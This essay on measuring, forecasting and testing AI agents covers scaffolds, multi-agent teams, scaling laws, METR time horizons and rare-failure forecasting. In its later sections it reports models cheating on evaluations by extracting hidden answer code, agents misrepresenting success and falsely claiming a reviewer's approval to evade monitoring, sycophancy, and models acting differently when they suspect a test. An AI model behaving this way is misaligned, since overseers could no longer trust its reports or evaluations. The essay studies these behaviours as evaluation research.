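The paper's most striking contrast is between two agents that differ in both model and scaffold, so it does not measure the effect of either. SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, about nine times as much, for a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. The comparisons of how much a model reasons before it acts are cleaner. Raising that setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 cases.

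Reading the trajectories also revealed causes of failure that the scores didn't show. One benchmark of web tasks told agents to return a blank if they could not find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer anyway and mark the failure in a separate field. Some agents then submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which the benchmark treated as their answer. Anyone looking only at the scores would have blamed the model for the result of conflicting instructions. On the three benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined most closely, agents also ran into a crashing browser, a missing file or a similar barrier in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though some of these barriers may not have caused the failure.

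### Same model, different partners

An agent's setting also includes other agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents whose outputs a program joins together, a centralised team under an orchestrator, a decentralised team that debates as peers, and a hybrid with both an orchestrator and peer messages. They combined these with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. They kept the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same, so a team of three agents had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

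Using a team of agents instead of a single agent could greatly help or harm performance. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, while the four kinds of team succeeded between 17% and 35% of the time. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

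The trajectories suggest why. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts it. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and their messages used up tokens they needed for reasoning. In the financial tasks, by contrast, one agent could read the news while another read company filings, and neither had to wait for the other.

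Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software engineering and command-line work. Their regression supports it less firmly than they suggest. The interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which tests the idea directly, is no longer significant ($p=0.105$) when the analysis allows for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score itself remains significant, but this may show only that easy tasks are easy for every arrangement of agents.

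They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures are easy to misread because they measure extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the trajectories, rather than failed tasks. The amplification in failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

### Predicting a set-up nobody has run

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results so that a developer could choose an arrangement without trying all five. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained 37% of the variation in success. A simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so measuring coordination barely helped to predict success. Still, the full equation picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% for the model's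 ability alone and 20% for guessing. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks used for fitting, and the researchers acknowledge that predicting success rates on a benchmark left out entirely is difficult.

Three newer models were then tested on a web-research benchmark. The equation gave identical predictions for all three because they had the same score for general ability.

| Arrangement | Predicted success | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
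|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralised | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralised | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation predicted every time that the hybrid would perform best, and it never did. The predictions for teams were off by only six percentage points on average, but the arrangements performed so similarly that this was enough to change their ranking. A developer who used the equation for these models would have paid for the most complicated arrangement and got a worse result than with a simpler team.

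The best team size is also hard to generalize from one study to another. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left to reason well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient size at about eight, where teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent. The two results need not conflict, because the second concerns token use, while the first assumes a fixed budget averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Kapoor and colleagues' logs contain about 115,000 tokens per run. The two counts may not cover the same tokens, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the limit of three or four agents reflects a small budget.

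### Agents as laboratory subjects

These experiments are possible because, as *AI Behavioral Science* explains, a researcher can change an agent's instructions, context or stated motives, keep everything else the same, and repeat the trial as often as necessary, which is rarely possible with people. For example, the shop could reset Davis's chat to the moment before she confirms, change one sentence and rerun the chat a thousand times.

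The agenda also recommends using such subjects to generate ideas about human behaviour. In a public goods game, for example, each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. Researchers can look for instructions that make a model contribute as people do, then treat the motives in those instructions as a possible explanation of people's behaviour. It is harder to tell whether simulated people can stand in for whole populations.

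Even with one subject, it is hard to keep everything else the same. The agenda cites a finding by Gui and Toubia that a model given a high price for one product also assumes that rival products are expensive, so changing one fact in the text in effect changes two. Likewise, telling the refund agent that Davis is furious may also suggest that the water bottle was faulty. Researchers can check for this by asking the model, under each version of the prompt, about the facts they meant to hold constant. Researchers also control only the inputs, and the process that turns them into behaviour stays hidden.

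### Reading the scaffold without running it

We can learn some facts about an agent without an experiment. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) estimated the autonomy of ten applications from their code. All ten used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves humans, and how well people can observe it.

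Particular settings determine many of the ratings. One setting controls whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never. Another controls whether the code it writes runs inside a container (a closed-off part of the computer) or directly on the machine. Eight of the ten applications received the high rating for actions, meaning their agents could run arbitrary code. Seven received the high rating for human involvement, meaning at least some of their agents never consulted the user.

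The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For actions, kappa was only 0.30. Developers add their own tools and combine frameworks, so a reader can easily miss something the agent can do. This is a serious weakness because an agent's possible actions matter most for the harm it could cause.

Inspecting an agent is a much better way to find out what it is permitted to do than to predict what it will do. Someone reading the refund agent's code could see that the return tool runs whether or not Davis has confirmed, but not how often the agent would fail to ask him. Human involvement can also be misleading, because an application may contain one agent that talks to the user and several others that work unsupervised in the background.

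The method's main advantage is that a reviewer can inspect a scaffold before anyone runs the agent, and even before its model exists. The method also gives evidence about what agents inherit, which is Tinbergen's question of evolution. Most of the ten applications kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, but one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code in a container. So whoever writes a framework's defaults influences many of the agents built with it.

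### Errors over a hundred steps

Permissions and single decisions do not show how an agent will fare on a long task. A common calculation assumes that each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that every step has to succeed. The whole task then succeeds with probability $p^n$:

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37,\qquad 0.999^{100}\approx 0.90 .$$

Under these assumptions, an agent with 99% success per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so a small improvement per step can make a large difference to long tasks.

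Real agents break both assumptions. Many errors are not fatal, because the agent sees the result of its action and can try again. If the chance of an error at each step is $e$ and the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the probability of success becomes

$$\left[1-e(1-r)\right]^n .$$

With $e=1\%$ and $r=90\%$, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents almost never completed a run on their two scientific coding benchmarks without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task, so hardly any run would have succeeded if every error had been fatal. Agents that fixed an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. This may overstate the benefit of repair, since errors may be easier to fix on easier tasks.

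Errors also tend to cluster. If half of all tasks are so familiar that the agent never errs, and it succeeds at 98% of steps on the other half, its average is still 99% per step. But it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks, because it finishes all the familiar ones and 13% of the rest. The refund agents in τ-bench showed a similar pattern, solving some tasks nearly every time and repeatedly failing others. But within a run, one error can cause more. A wrong order number, for example, stays in the prompt, and the agent may base its next ten requests on it.

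Repair depends on the tools as well as the model. If the agent looks up the wrong Mei Davis, it can search again, but if it files a return without her consent, it can't undo the mistake just by noticing it. A shop can raise $r$ without changing the model by having tools return clear error messages and by adding a delay before a refund takes effect. Partners can also help. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, failures to use earlier information fell from at least 15.8% with a single agent to 8.3% with a centralised team. But partners also introduce new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which reached 12.4% in hybrid teams.

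### When the model or the setting changes

The main objection to explaining agents from the outside is that patterns in their behavior may not last. A record of what an agent did under certain conditions gives no reason to expect the same from a new model or in a new shop. The equation that selected the hybrid all three times is an example.

*AI Behavioral Science* accepts much of the objection. It calls findings about proprietary models "dated observations of a moving target", because a provider can change a model between two tests without telling anyone. Kapoor and colleagues ran into this when some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged name. The agenda also notes that one model may have several modes of behaviour. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on one narrow task, its answers to unrelated questions became broadly misaligned, so tests done before that training would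 not have described its later behaviour.

Some remedies involve keeping good records. Researchers can state the exact model, date and prompt, report the full range of responses across many wordings, and rerun a fixed set of cases to detect changes. They can also repeat a study on a model with public weights, which nobody can alter afterwards. These precautions let researchers detect when a finding no longer holds, but do not keep it from becoming outdated.

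Another reply is that explanations based on a model's internals face the same problem. The probe that predicted a web agent's errors became much less accurate when the format of the action list changed. This is true, but it shows only that behavioural findings are not alone in having the problem.

Some regularities do carry over to newer models, and knowing their causes helps to identify which. Kim and colleagues checked five general findings on each of the three newer models, and 11 of the 15 checks succeeded. On all three, the best arrangement was a centralised or decentralised team, although the equation had not predicted this. But the finding that independent agents do worse than a single agent held for GPT-5.2 and failed for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The explanation for the failures on PlanCraft, that dividing a strictly ordered task uses up a limited budget on messages, does not depend on any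 particular model. It also implies that the effect should shrink when the budget grows or messages use less of it. A developer can check those conditions before anyone runs the agent.

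## Predicting an agent before it is trained

Before training begins, a developer has to forecast what a new model will be like from records of earlier models, the plan for the new one, and small trial versions that it can train, because there is no agent yet to probe, steer or rerun. The developer can often forecast very accurately how well the new model will predict text. Forecasting what the model will be able to do as an agent is harder, and forecasting what it will tend to do is harder still.

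### Scaling laws

During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, researchers track its loss. This is the average of $-\log p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls with the amount of computation $C$ used in training, and the fall follows a regular curve called a scaling law:

$$L(C)=L_0+aC^{-b}.$$

$L_0$ is the loss that remains no matter how much compute the developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss. A developer trains several small models with the same recipe, fits $L_0$, $a$ and $b$ to their losses, and uses the fitted curve to predict the large model's loss at its planned compute.

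Because the exponent $b$ is small, reducing the loss takes large increases in compute. If $b=0.05$, a thousandfold rise in compute leaves about 71% of the reducible loss ($1000^{-0.05}\approx 0.71$), and halving that loss takes about a million times the compute. A small exponent also means that errors in estimating it change the forecast less. Over a ten-thousandfold extrapolation in compute, $b=0.05$ leaves 63% of the reducible loss and $b=0.06$ leaves 58%, so a developer who misjudged the exponent by a fifth would still make a close forecast.

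The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

The fitted constants hold only for one training recipe. Better data or a better architecture shifts the whole curve, so compute alone is a poor guide to how strong a model will be. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. McCandlish thinks people often overestimate the figure.

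### Why abilities are harder to forecast than loss

A company deploying a refund agent cares about what the agent can do rather than its loss. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues argued that loss is predictable while particular abilities can appear abruptly. One of their examples was three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got under 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

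Some of this surprise comes from how answers are scored. Suppose three models get each digit of a three-digit answer right 20%, 43% and 93% of the time. They will get the whole answer right about 0.8%, 8% and 80% of the time, so a fairly steady improvement looks like a leap. A researcher who tracks single digits could predict the leap, but only by knowing in advance which finer measure to track. The whole-answer score still matters, because a customer needs the entire refund to be right.

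OpenAI used a finer measure when it forecast GPT-4's coding scores. On a set of short programming problems, its researchers fitted

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right]=\alpha C^{-k}$$

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The hardest problems show the limit of the method. If the small models never solve a problem, the logarithm of their pass rate has no finite value, and there is nothing to extrapolate. Abilities that no earlier model has are the ones people would most like to foresee.

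A trend can also reverse. In one task from the same report, models judge whether a bet was wise after it happened to turn out badly. Earlier models had become worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

Since then, a second stage of training has weakened the link between loss and ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Much of what makes a model useful as an agent comes from this stage, which pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve two weeks after OpenAI had published its own. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post, lists four OpenAI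 models with their scores on an index that merges many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss by a clear margin, yet it scores 12 points below o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Even a perfect forecast of loss would not have predicted most of these differences.

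### The length of task an agent can finish

Because of this gap, most forecasts of agents extend a trend in what agents have already done, rather than predicting from the loss. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time humans need for tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

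To measure it, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task several times and fits a curve,

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h-\log t)\bigr),$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ again gives a probability. At $t=h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are. The agent itself is usually several times faster than a person on those it completes.

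An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The refund agents in τ-bench were similarly uneven.

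A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that if errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, as in the $p^n$ calculation for long tasks, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice of threshold affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate.

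Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. If it doubles every $d$ months, then after $m$ months

$$h(m)=h_0\cdot 2^{m/d}.$$

Starting from one hour, two years of growth give about 11 hours if $d=7$ and 64 hours if $d=4$, and both rates were plausible readings of the same data. A modest error in the rate compounds over time, whereas a modest error in the exponent of a scaling law hardly matters.

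### How the forecasts turned out

The faster rate has fitted better. Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours. Doubling every seven months from o3's level would have produced just under five hours by then, and doubling every four months almost ten. This check is rough because it uses only two models, which METR measured with different sets of tasks, but the full series also supports the faster rate. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. By October 2026 the estimate was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

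Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated that within five years, agents could automate many software tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours). Counting from Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach that length in spring 2028 at the older rate and in mid-2027 at the newer one.

Statisticians have questioned what such a line measures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 were almost equally hard for the models, while outside that range longer tasks were harder. An agent's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, but rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. This is a good reason to distrust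 a growth rate fitted while agents were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but it does not explain the recent growth, because o3 was already past 30 minutes.

Measurement is now a bigger problem than the formula. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short, and as of October 2026 it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The trend may well continue, but the published series can no longer confirm it.

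The tasks are also unusually tidy. Most are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with complete instructions and answers that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A refund agent has to deal with customers who change their minds, so a time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how well it will perform.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on particular benchmarks instead. They compared six methods by backtesting, which means hiding later results and predicting them from earlier ones. With the method they chose, they first fitted a line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, a score computed from people's votes between pairs of models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score. For January 2026, they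 predicted that agents in a simple scaffold would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and that the best agents would score 87%.

Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. The forecast for the best agents was therefore about six points too high, a fair result for a prediction made nearly a year ahead. The overestimate is surprising because the researchers had warned that their method might predict scores that were too low, since it took no account of models that improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. The last unsolved tasks in a benchmark may be unusually hard or faulty, which a smooth curve cannot capture.

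### An index, and a model that beat its trend

A single benchmark stops being informative once agents solve nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch fitted a line to the 13 models that set a record on release, using data up to 1 September 2026, and found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending the line to 12 November gives a predicted best score of 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

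Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported its score as 174. That is at the very top of the 90% interval, and the trend line does not reach it until April 2027. One result at the edge of the interval does not refute the trend, but it is the sort of result we would expect to see first if progress had sped up.

Progress has sped up before. Models without the newer reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. Extending that older trend to November 2026 would have given a score of about 146. The forecast would have been wrong because of a new training method, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier scores. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three of four measures of capability, but it was concentrated in programming and mathematics, so it may not extend to other work.

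The agents themselves may cause another acceleration, since they now help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when all developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

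Public trends also include new models late. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noticed that Kaplan's post includes an internal model that scores 186.3 on Anthropic's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A developer may already have the model that will be the next point on the public trend.

Even an exact forecast of a model's score on the index would not be enough to predict what the model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours, which nobody could have predicted from a score of 174. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

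### Can propensities be forecast too?

There is far less evidence about propensities, only a few experiments on how particular tendencies change with scale and some comparisons between one model and its predecessor. No published trend line predicts how often the next generation of agents will hide a mistake or file a return without asking.

The closest thing to a scaling law for propensities comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Perez and colleagues tested one family of models, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each question followed a short biography that hinted at the user's opinions. Larger models were more sycophantic, and the largest gave the answer that matched the user's views over 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. In 2022,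 someone could have extended that curve to forecast how sycophantic even larger models would be. But the curve covered only answers to questions, and an agent can behave quite differently from the model inside it.

More recent work has not found such a clear direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, or mistakes that repeat every time, and variance, or mistakes that differ from run to run. A refund agent shows bias if it always favours loud customers, and high variance if it grants a request on Monday and refuses the same request on Tuesday. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The effect of scale differed between experiments, but larger models were less consistent in several of them. These results therefore don't provide a general rule for whether a tendency grows or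 shrinks with scale, which is the least a forecaster would need to know.

Comparisons between generations are also hard to extrapolate from. Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Between the two models, the Epoch index rose from 157.7 to 162.5 (Epoch scored Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5). Capability therefore went up while measured misbehaviour stayed about level, though the average can hide changes in the kind of misbehaviour, such as Mythos 5's occasional destructive actions in service of a user's goal. The improvement from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is also a weak basis for a trend, since part of it apparently depended on the newer model suspecting that it was being tested.

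There are reasons to expect this difficulty to last. Developers always want lower loss, and they can measure it the same way for years. With propensities, they look for bad behaviour, train against what they find, and write new tests because the old ones no longer reveal much. A trend in the results therefore reflects the developer's efforts and the choice of tests as well as the models. A forecast based on compute would also miss the kind of broad change that Betley and colleagues produced with narrow training.

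A developer could still use OpenAI's method for GPT-4 by training a series of small models with the recipe planned for the large one, testing them all in the same scenarios, and fitting a curve to how the rate of each kind of misbehaviour changes with size. This would at least keep the recipe and the tests constant. The method would work best for common tendencies like sycophancy, since rare failures are hard to count even in a finished model. It would also face the same obstacle as it did with the hardest coding problems. A small model may never delete incriminating files because it can't find them, in which case its behaviour isn't evidence of what a larger model that can find them would do.

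## Testing an agent before it is released

Once an agent is trained, its developer can test the agent itself instead of inferring its propensities from smaller models. The developer can put it in a situation, watch what it does, and repeat this as often as the budget allows. It is harder to know how well these tests predict what the agent will do in real use, where there are many more runs and nobody has designed the situations.

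### What goes into a test

Testing the refund agent involves several choices that affect the result. The tester has to choose a task, such as Mei Davis's request, and an environment, such as a copy of the shop's database with another LLM playing Davis. The tester also has to decide what the agent may do, how many times to run it, and how to grade the runs.

A test task usually stands in for something the tester can't try directly. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), testers list the ways a system could cause harm, then design proxy tasks to estimate its ability to do so. Running a proxy task can't show that it is a good proxy. Testers have to assume that it is, so the paper argues that developers should state such assumptions openly.

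The environment includes the scaffold and its settings, so a test score reflects both these and the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a public set of interactive puzzles with the official scaffold, and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on compaction and let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

Permissions depend on the purpose of the test. Testers usually remove restrictions when they want to find the most an agent can do. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

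Grading caused the most trouble in that evaluation. METR measured the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success (eWEEK, 2026). Discarding the runs in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (R&D World). METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

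The conclusions a tester can draw also depend on whether the test measures a capability or a propensity. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success conclusively establishes a lower bound on capability, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. A failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold. For propensities, a single run in which the agent misbehaves proves that the behaviour is possible, but runs without misbehaviour give only statistical evidence about situations like those in the test. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls testing whether a model will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do.

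### What ten thousand clean runs rule out

Suppose the refund agent files a return without the customer's consent with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

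If an agent completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. At a million runs a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show this. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million test runs without a failure.

Whether 300 failures are acceptable depends on their consequences. If the agent wrongly refunds a $54.04 water bottle each time, the shop could lose about $16,000 a day, some of which it could recover. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the same bound is too high.

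This bound holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$, so a grader that misses half doubles it to 600 failures a day. The grader in τ-bench would catch none of the unauthorised returns, so a clean score there would give no bound on how often they happen.

The runs must also be independent, which repeating the same cases doesn't achieve. If the fault appears only with a type of customer that makes up 1% of all customers, a tester who simulates 100 randomly chosen customers 100 times each has a 37% chance of including none of that type in any of the 10,000 runs.

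### Forecasting failures from near misses

A grader that records only pass or fail discards information, because some clean runs come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures that did not appear in a small test. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both gave clean responses may have very different probabilities, such as one in a billion and one in ten thousand.

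Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. A result from extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare maxima, led Jones and colleagues to expect that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx K\,n^{-c},$$

where $K$ and $c$ are constants. They fit the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

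Suppose that the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of one in ten thousand. The logarithm of the probability has then shrunk in magnitude by a third as $n$ rose tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst query in 100,000 will produce the bad behaviour about once in 60 tries, and the worst in a million about once in 15. A developer who had sampled one response to each of a thousand queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

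Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating up to 100,000 queries, fitting the line to a small part of them, and comparing the forecast with the rest. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for such requests, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample instead of its extremes.

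The researchers also tested the method on propensities, using 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that set up an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that the model would choose that option, with an average error of 0.05. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the bad option the more likely one.

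This is probably the best available answer to the $3/n$ problem, but it is difficult to apply to an agent. When the unwanted behaviour is one particular sentence, researchers can calculate its probability directly from the model. But an unauthorised refund can happen in many ways over many calls, so a tester would have to estimate its probability by rerunning the whole conversation, and would need something like a million runs to measure a one-in-a-million chance. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the option a model chooses in a questionnaire may not reflect what it does when it can act freely, and they assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

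### Replaying real work

Replaying records of real use can make that assumption more plausible. The tester has the new model continue a recorded task, while another model simulates the tools' responses so that the new model's actions have no real effects. OpenAI now does something similar with its own staff's work. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites a section of the September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal Codex traffic. Sol is a cheaper model that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, nearly matches the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on coding and professional work.

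Records of real use also show which failures are common enough to look for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring, for instance by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work. An agent that fails 2% of the time has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150 independent runs, so a developer can easily do enough runs to detect such problems.

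Replay works less well for a model that is much stronger than the agents in the records. The stronger model may approach a task in ways not seen in the earlier sessions, and users may give it work they would not have trusted its predecessor to do. A new agent can also behave differently in a replay because it detects that the tools' responses are invented.

### When the agent recognises the test

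Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was a minor problem until recently. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, described a rise in evaluation awareness from 1% or 2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the grading script during the test.

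In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The model may have suspected a test in considerably more transcripts, because, as cheema explains, the figure excludes those in which it suspected a test but did not act on the suspicion.

cheema distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance, which is how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's written principles for Claude permit the model to mention such suspicions, but encourage it to behave as if the consequences may be real. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test and its results would still be valid.

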